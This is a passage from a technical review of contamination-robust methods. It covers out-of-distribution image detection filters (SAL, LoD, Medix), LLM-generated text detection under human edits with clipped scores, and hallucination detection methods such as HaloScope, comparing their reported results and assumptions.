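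### Medix removes images that shift the median

Medix starts from the same gradients and reference gradient as SAL. It takes the median of the wild gradients separately for each weight and measures the distance from this vector of medians to the reference gradient. For each wild image, it calculates how much this distance would shrink without that image. It removes the k images with the largest effect, makes them candidates, and repeats until the largest remaining effect is negligible.

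A median is robust because extreme values have little influence on it, but this also discards information. Suppose the gradients for one weight are −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 9, so the median is 0.2. Removing either the 9 or the 0.5 lowers the median to 0.1, closer to the reference of 0. An image's effect depends on which side of each median its gradient lies, regardless of distance. The filter can still work with thousands of weights, because novelties may lie on the wrong side for many of them at once. It resembles the sign test that Huber's test reduces to near its contamination limit.

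The theorems in *Medix* cover an ideal filter that is given the number of nominal wild images and keeps the selection of exactly that size whose medians are closest to the reference. The actual algorithm only approximates the search for this selection. According to the theorems, the ideal filter wrongly discards at most a share π/(1 − π) of the nominal images, apart from sampling error. But this bound holds for any filter that keeps the right number of images, because such a filter keeps one novelty for each nominal image it discards, so it can't discard more nominal images than there are novelties.

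The bound on missed novelties includes the term (1 − π)/(2π), which is 50% when π is one half, 100% when π is one third, and 450% when π is 10%. The bound is uninformative at π = 10% because the median stays close to the nominal value as long as fewer than half of the kept images are novel, so the filter can keep every novelty without moving the median far.

In a simulation, the Medix filter caught only 87.5% of the novelties, which lay about 37 standard deviations from the nearest nominal class. A simple distance threshold would make practically no errors at that distance.

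### Results on CIFAR-100

The next table gives the average FPR95, in percent, over the five novelty data sets used to test WOODS. Outlier exposure, energy training and WOODS train on the whole mixture, while the other three methods filter it first.

| Novelty share π | Outlier exposure | Energy training | WOODS | SAL | LoD | Medix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6 | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.8 | – | – |
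| 10% | 18.9 | 19.7 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 1.6 | – |
| 50% | 14.3 | 14.7 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 7.1 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | – |

At π = 10%, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for the WOODS variant with the additional network. Nearly nine tenths of this difference comes from Places365, where SAL's FPR95 was 3.53% and the variant's was 29.58%. On three of the other data sets, both methods had an FPR95 close to zero. SAL's classification accuracy was 1.5 points lower than the variant's. With a different network, ResNet-34, the average FPR95 fell by a similar amount, from 8.32% to 1.61%.

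The main comparison in *Medix* omits SAL, although Medix uses SAL's second stage. The two methods' results are still easy to compare, because *Medix* reports the same CIFAR-100 figures for WOODS and outlier exposure as Du and colleagues do for π = 50%. On Places365, Medix has an FPR95 of 15.99% and SAL 1.27%. With the much larger ImageNet-1k as nominal data and textures as novelties, WOODS also did slightly better than Medix, with 5.43% against 7.53%.

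These results are for matched novelties, meaning that the novelties in the test set come from the same data set as those in the wild mixture. Du and colleagues put 70% of each novelty data set into the wild mixture and tested on the rest, except for SVHN, which has separate training and test images. Geng and colleagues use the same design, as does *Medix*.

The way settings were chosen also favors some methods more than others. Du and colleagues list their training settings but don't explain how they chose them. Setting a threshold that 95% of nominal images stay below requires no labeled novelties, and LoD needs no threshold. For Medix, the researchers chose k and the stopping rule to maximize detection performance, which a user without labeled novelties cannot do. Detection of SVHN was not very sensitive to this choice, with an FPR95 between 0.16% and 0.68% for the three combinations they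 compared.

The advantage over WOODS is smaller when the novelties in the mixture differ from those in the test data. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as nominal data and added random web images to the mixture. On five other novelty data sets, SAL had a lower average FPR95 than WOODS (7.5% against 9.6%), but WOODS had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.979 against 0.975). Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer random images and obtained an FPR95 of 5.7% for LoD, 8.1% for SAL and 9.8% for WOODS.

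Their result for outlier exposure was 57%, compared with 18% in the earlier experiment. Such a large gap for the same method suggests that the implementation or settings matter as much as the idea behind a method. Shah's independent test of WOODS did not include a filtering method, so the comparisons above all come from researchers presenting their own methods.

### When the filter errs

Du and colleagues measured SAL's filtering errors with CIFAR-100 as nominal data and textures as novelties. The fourth column of the table follows from the first three.

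| Novelty share π | Novelties missed by the filter | Nominal wild images selected | Nominal share of candidates | FPR95 of the final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 48% | 5.77% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 32% | 5.73% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 19% | 5.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 6% | 5.64% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 1% | 5.88% |

When π = 5%, nearly half of the candidates are nominal, yet the final detector performs about as well as when π = 90%. Filtering still raises the share of novelties in the training data from 5% to 52%, which reduces a factor in the error bounds for unlabeled data from 20 to about 2.

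At π = 10%, the second classifier misses only 5.7% of the textures, while the filter misses about 30%. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the second classifier would also miss about 30%, because all the candidates are images that the filter selected and it would learn to accept every other image. It probably misses fewer because the network gives similar outputs for similar images, so it also flags textures that resemble the selected ones. The filter's score alone has an average FPR95 of 33.6% over the five data sets.

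Training on the whole mixture to estimate the density ratio has no such built-in error, so filtering cannot improve on it with unlimited data. But filtering lets the network learn from fewer novelties, because fewer nominal images obscure them. The comparisons with WOODS do not isolate this effect, because SAL also differs from WOODS in its loss and classifier. A direct test would train SAL's second classifier on the unfiltered mixture.

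A poor filter gives worse results than no filter. *Medix* reports a test in which the filter selected the wild images with the lowest class probabilities, while the second stage stayed the same. With CIFAR-100 as nominal data, the FPR95 was 35.4% on SVHN and 55.5% on textures, compared with 2.9% and 22.9% for outlier exposure on the whole unfiltered mixture. Du and colleagues found the same when they replaced their score with the length of another gradient, which gave an average FPR95 of 23.8%, compared with 18.9% for outlier exposure. When they kept their score but calculated the gradients with random instead of predicted labels, the average rose to 57.4%.

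One could also use the unselected images as additional nominal training data, but at π = 10%, about 3.3% of them would be textures, which would contaminate the reference sample. In the experiment, adding them lowered the average FPR95 from 1.88% to 1.72% but raised the FPR95 on SVHN from 0.07% to 1.23%.

### Novelties that resemble nominal classes

In most of these experiments, the nominal images and the novelties come from separate data sets, which may differ in resolution or style as well as content. Geng and colleagues made the task harder by randomly dividing the classes of a single data set into nominal and novel ones. In two further tests, the nominal classes came from CIFAR-10 and the novel ones from CIFAR-100, a closely related data set. The table gives the FPR95 in percent, averaged over five random divisions.

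| Method | CIFAR-10, π = 10% | CIFAR-10, π = 90% | Tiny ImageNet, π = 10% | Tiny ImageNet, π = 90% | Average of four tests, π = 10% | Average of four tests, π = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 30.8 | 6.4 | 82.3 | 67.5 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Energy training | 38.4 | 3.0 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 16.3 |
| WOODS | 32.3 | 12.8 | 74.6 | 68.0 | 37.9 | 25.6 |
| SAL | 13.0 | 13.0 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 19.2 | 19.4 |
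| LoD | 2.6 | 2.2 | 47.6 | 45.2 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Filtering helps most at π = 10%, where SAL has roughly half the error of the methods that use the whole mixture. Those methods improve greatly as π rises, while SAL does not improve. At 90%, energy training has a lower average FPR95 than SAL, and on CIFAR-10 the difference is 10 points.

One would expect this if SAL's remaining errors come from its filter. When a classifier confidently labels a novel truck as a nominal car, the gradient is small, and adding more such trucks does not make it larger. LoD trains its filter on the mixture, so it can learn what trucks look like from the wild images. On Tiny ImageNet, even LoD misses almost half of the novelties.

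Du and colleagues also tested novelties that resemble the nominal classes. With all of CIFAR-10 as nominal data and CIFAR-100 as novelties, SAL had an FPR95 of 24.5% and WOODS 38.9%. With one half of CIFAR-100 as nominal data and the other half as novelties, SAL had 29.7% and WOODS 41.3%.

### Very small novelty shares

Du and colleagues report results for π as low as 5%, and Geng and colleagues for π as low as 10%. The main experiments with Medix use 50%. Each filter could fail in a different way at lower values of π.

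SAL's direction v is the one along which the wild gradients vary most. Suppose nominal gradients are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and novel ones are (0, 5). The nominal images contribute 1 − π to the average squared projection along the first axis, and the novelties contribute 25π along the second. At π = 10%, v points along the second axis and the filter separates the two groups perfectly. Below about 3.8%, v switches to the first axis, so every novelty scores 0 and every nominal image scores 1.

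Even if v is right, a fixed threshold selects a fixed share of the nominal images. If the error rates measured at π = 5% also held at 1%, about 83% of the candidates would be nominal. These would be the nominal images with the most unusual gradients, so the detector would learn to flag rare nominal images along with the novelties.

LoD always finds two clusters, even when there are no novelties. Suppose that the average losses of nominal images are normally distributed and that every novelty's average loss is five standard deviations below their mean. At π = 10%, the best division puts every novelty and less than 1% of the nominal images in the low-loss cluster. At π = 1%, splitting the nominal images reduces the squared distances within clusters more than separating the novelties does. The low-loss cluster then contains about 46% of the nominal images, and only 2% of the images in it are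 novel.

For Medix, the researchers considered values of k between 4,000 and 20,000 images per round. With 1,250 novelties among 25,000 wild images (π = 5%), even k = 4,000 would select at least 2,750 nominal images in the first round. A smaller k would avoid this but require more rounds, and filtering about 15,000 images already took 75 to 91 minutes on a fast graphics processor.

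## Evidence from language-model text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a distribution that depends on the text so far. A detector can pool evidence from hundreds of tokens even in a short document, and clipping helps most when evidence is pooled. Researchers have applied the contamination formula to such text in two ways. They treat human editing as contamination that a test for machine-written text should withstand, but in hallucination detection the contamination is the target, namely the model's fluent but false statements.

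### Human edits in machine text

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) tests whether a human or one particular language model wrote a text. Under the human hypothesis, each token follows a distribution that depends on the previous K tokens. Because writers differ, this hypothesis includes a class of such distributions. Under the machine hypothesis, each token follows the language model's distribution with probability 1 − ε and an arbitrary one with probability ε. The arbitrary distribution may depend on all earlier tokens, so an editor can adapt each change to the text so far.

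An error exponent, E, measures how difficult detection is. Among tests whose worst-case false alarm rate approaches zero as texts get longer, the best has a worst-case miss rate that shrinks roughly like exp(−En), where n is the number of tokens. E is positive if detection is possible and zero if it is not.

Detection is impossible exactly when the editor can turn machine text into text that an admissible human could have written. Suppose there are only two tokens. The machine uses them 80% and 20% of the time, and the only human writer uses them 40% and 60% of the time. At ε = 50%, the machine's own tokens make up 40% and 10% of the text, so the editor can reproduce the human's distribution by always inserting the second token. At ε = 25%, the first token still makes up at least 60% of the text, so the editor cannot bring it down to the human's 40%.

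For each writer, there is a largest factor by which the machine's probability for a token exceeds the writer's in the same context. If R is the smallest of these factors across all writers, detection is possible if ε is below 1 − 1/R, which is 50% in the example. If the human text could also be contaminated, Huber's neighborhoods would already meet at ε = 29%.

This limit may make detection in real language look easier than it is. If R is 20, detection is possible at any ε below 95%. But the revealing context may occur only once in a million words, and the theorem doesn't give a text length at which the test becomes reliable.

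### Clipping from below

For each candidate writer, the test gives a token x the score

max{log[(1 − ε)p1(x)/p0(x)], log c},

where p1 and p0 are the machine's and the writer's probabilities given the preceding tokens. This is the log likelihood ratio between the writer and the contaminated machine distribution closest to that writer, and c is the constant that makes the latter sum to 1. The test attributes the text to a human if the average score is low enough for at least one of a finite set of representative writers.

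The test therefore clips evidence of human authorship but not evidence of machine authorship, because the model allows no contamination in human text. In the two-token example with ε = 25%, c is 2/3. The first token favors the machine by 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, because its likelihood ratio is multiplied by 1 − ε. The second token favors the human by 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, because of clipping. The error exponent falls from 0.38 to 0.08, so reaching a very low miss rate requires nearly five times as many tokens. Li and colleagues prove that the test succeeds whenever any test can, but not that it attains the best exponent when there are many possible writers.

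One-sided clipping leaves human authors open to false alarms. If a grammar tool inserts a few phrases that are far more typical of the machine, their scores have no upper limit tied to ε and can outweigh the rest of the text. Protecting against this would require clipping from above as well.

### Clipping the scores of existing detectors

In practice, nobody knows the class of human writers or ε. Li and colleagues therefore also study existing detectors that average a score over all tokens, which they modify by raising every score below a chosen floor to that floor.

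Suppose the average score is 0 for human text and 1 for machine text in every context, and the editor can always insert a token that scores −9. The average for machine text then drops to the human level at ε = 10%. A floor that raises all lower scores to −2 makes each inserted token reduce the average much less. If the floor affects 2% of human tokens, it raises the human average by at most 0.14, and the clipped test can distinguish machine text from human text in the long run for any ε below about 29%. The floor also removes genuine evidence of human authorship, so it improves the guarantee only if ε exceeds the share of human tokens it affects.

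The main experiment used Wikipedia passages, news articles and stories, each with three language models. The models wrote continuations of about 220 tokens, and the researchers replaced parts of these with human passages. They used separate human texts to set every threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the percentage of machine texts detected, averaged over the nine combinations of text type and model.

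| Detector | Unedited, plain | Unedited, clipped | 20% replaced, plain | 20% replaced, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log likelihood | 62.6 | 59.7 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Rank | 70.7 | 65.4 | 0.1 | 21.5 |
| LRR | 71.2 | 67.7 | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Entropy gap | 91.6 | 87.5 | 61.5 | 84.6 |
| Binoculars | 92.0 | 92.5 | 58.8 | 85.7 |

"Rank" is the average position of the text's tokens in the model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. A single token in position 20,000 raises the average of a 220-token text by about 90, which explains why this detector's performance collapses without clipping. LRR divides the average surprise (a token's negative log probability) by the average log rank. The entropy gap compares the surprise with its expected value under the model, and Binoculars compares the surprise with a value calculated from two models.

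On RAID, a benchmark with eleven kinds of alteration, most detectors gained less from clipping. The rank detector was an exception: clipping raised its detection rate from 22% to 53% on text with changed capitalization. LRR improved from 39% to 48% on paraphrased text. Binoculars gained 0.4 points on text with changed capitalization and nothing on paraphrased text. Paraphrasing may change many token scores moderately instead of producing a few extreme ones, in which case a floor on the scores has little effect.

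The RAID results also depend on knowledge that a user would lack. Li and colleagues used labeled examples to choose a separate floor for each kind of alteration or each range of editing rates. In the main experiment, they used one floor per detector and combination for all editing rates, but they chose it on texts with the same kinds of replacement as the test texts.

### HaloScope's search for hallucinations

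*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) cites Huber's model for a different mixture. A language model's unlabeled answers, paired with their questions, follow (1 − π)P_true + πP_hal, where P_true is the distribution for truthful answers and P_hal the distribution for hallucinated ones. The method adapts SAL's singular-vector filter but replaces gradients with embeddings. Each embedding consists of the language model's activations in one layer at the last token of a question and its answer. After subtracting the average embedding, HaloScope scores each answer by its embedding's squared projections onto the top k singular vectors, weighted by the corresponding singular values. It labels answers scoring above a threshold as hallucinated and the rest as truthful, then trains a small neural network to separate the two groups.

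Unlike SAL, HaloScope has no reference sample, so the theorems on learning from nominal and unlabeled data do not apply. To tell which group contains the hallucinations, it assumes that they lie farther from the average.

Whether hallucinated answers score higher than truthful ones depends on π, the share of answers that are hallucinated. Suppose the two groups differ only in their mean along one direction, by a distance d. After centering, truthful answers are πd from zero and hallucinated ones are (1 − π)d from zero. The score is the squared distance, so at π = 10% hallucinated answers score 81 times as high as truthful ones. At 50% the scores are equal, and above 50% truthful answers score higher.

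The 2024 HaloScope experiments used four question-answering data sets and models that are now old. With LLaMA-2-7B, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.940 on TyDiQA-GP, a reading comprehension test. It led the best competitor by 11 and 14 points on these two sets, but by less than 2 points on TriviaQA and CoQA. A classifier trained on fully labeled answers reached 0.810 on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA test set has only about 200 questions, so a single AUROC has a standard error of about three points.

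Du and colleagues used 100 question-answer pairs with known correct answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold, though they describe the method as free of manual annotation.

### Successors and a less favorable test

Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, keep the mixture model but add 32 or 64 labeled answers. Their method, TSV, learns a vector and adds it to the model's internal activations so that truthful and hallucinated answers form separate clusters. It then labels the unlabeled answers so that the share of hallucinations matches the share in the labeled set, and trains again with the 128 answers whose labels are most certain.

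With LLaMA-3.1-8B, TSV reached an AUROC of 0.842 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.706 for HaloScope. TSV reached 0.809 without the unlabeled answers, so most of the improvement came from the labels and the learned vector. On the other three data sets, the unlabeled answers added between 3 and 5 points. The estimate of π is rough, because a share of 30% estimated from 32 random answers has a standard error of 8 points.

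*Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025) criticizes HaloScope for needing unlabeled data from the same distribution as the test data. It instead proposes prompting a language model to write false answers for training, though these may differ from the errors that models make unintentionally.

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used newer models to compare 16 detectors on 17 data sets. The table gives the average AUROC on the question-answering data sets. Perplexity, which needs no training, measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. SAPLMA trains a classifier on labeled answers.

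| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.606 | 0.609 | 0.592 | 0.566 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

The *OpenHalDet* version of HaloScope is not an exact replication. It averages last-layer embeddings over all tokens of the answer, whereas the original worked best with the last token in a middle layer. But the new version had an advantage, because it used the training labels to choose its settings and the direction of the score. The results are strong evidence that HaloScope's performance depends on implementation and model, and weaker evidence against the original version.

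### How well the mixture model fits text

HaloScope's model treats answers as independent draws. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, provide data to check this. They labeled 400 real conversations from 2023, each with two answers, and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers. If errors were independent, both answers would be wrong in about 39 conversations. The number calculated from the published totals is 88. Because errors cluster in this way, the 800 answers carry less information than 800 independent ones would. Hard topics and weak models probably explain much of the clustering.

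Tokens depend on each other even more strongly. The theorem on machine text allows for this dependence, but its proof requires texts long enough for every context to appear about as often as expected. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and K = 2, there are 2.5 billion possible contexts, and a text of 220 tokens can contain at most 220 of them.

Real edits also differ from the contamination model in two ways. In the model, the machine continues from each inserted token. When someone edits a finished text, the later tokens still follow from the original wording, so they may look improbable after the new wording. Editors also replace whole passages, while the model limits the probability of contamination to ε at every token. The main experiment departed from the model in both ways, yet clipping still helped. A floor limits the damage from each low score whether the edits are scattered or adjacent.

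The contaminating fraction will probably vary, since one writer may correct a few words while another may rewrite half the text. Ren and colleagues found an overall hallucination rate of 31.4%, but 60% for mathematical questions. In the calculation above, HaloScope's score would rank answers correctly at 31.4% and in reverse at 60%. Truthful answers also look different from topic to topic, so the main directions of variation in a mixed sample may reflect topic instead of truth. Du and colleagues leave differences between the unlabeled and test data to future work.

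For machine text, the researchers know the origin of each passage because they created the mixture. By convention, they still count a text as machine-written after replacing half of it. The truth of an answer is harder to establish. Du and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to a reference answer, measured automatically, exceeded 0.5. *OpenHalDet* used the language model GPT-4o-mini to compare answers with references and excluded answers that admitted ignorance. Human labels are uncertain too. Three trained annotators of the real conversations had an agreement of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

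Wrong labels make a good detector look worse than it is. If 10% of the answers labeled truthful are hallucinated and 10% of those labeled hallucinated are truthful, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 will have a measured AUROC of 0.82, provided the labeling errors are unrelated to its score.

### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies measures a contamination-based detector in a deployed system. The conversations that Ren and colleagues labeled come closest, since real users wrote the questions. But the researchers kept only short English conversations and excluded topics such as stories and code. They used the data to test ordinary language models as judges of the answers, and found the models' performance inadequate.

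Deployment would also change the share of flags that are correct. If one essay in ten were machine text with a fifth of it replaced, and the clipped Binoculars detector performed as in the main experiment, it would flag 86% of the machine essays and 5% of the human ones. About a third of the flagged essays would then be human-written.
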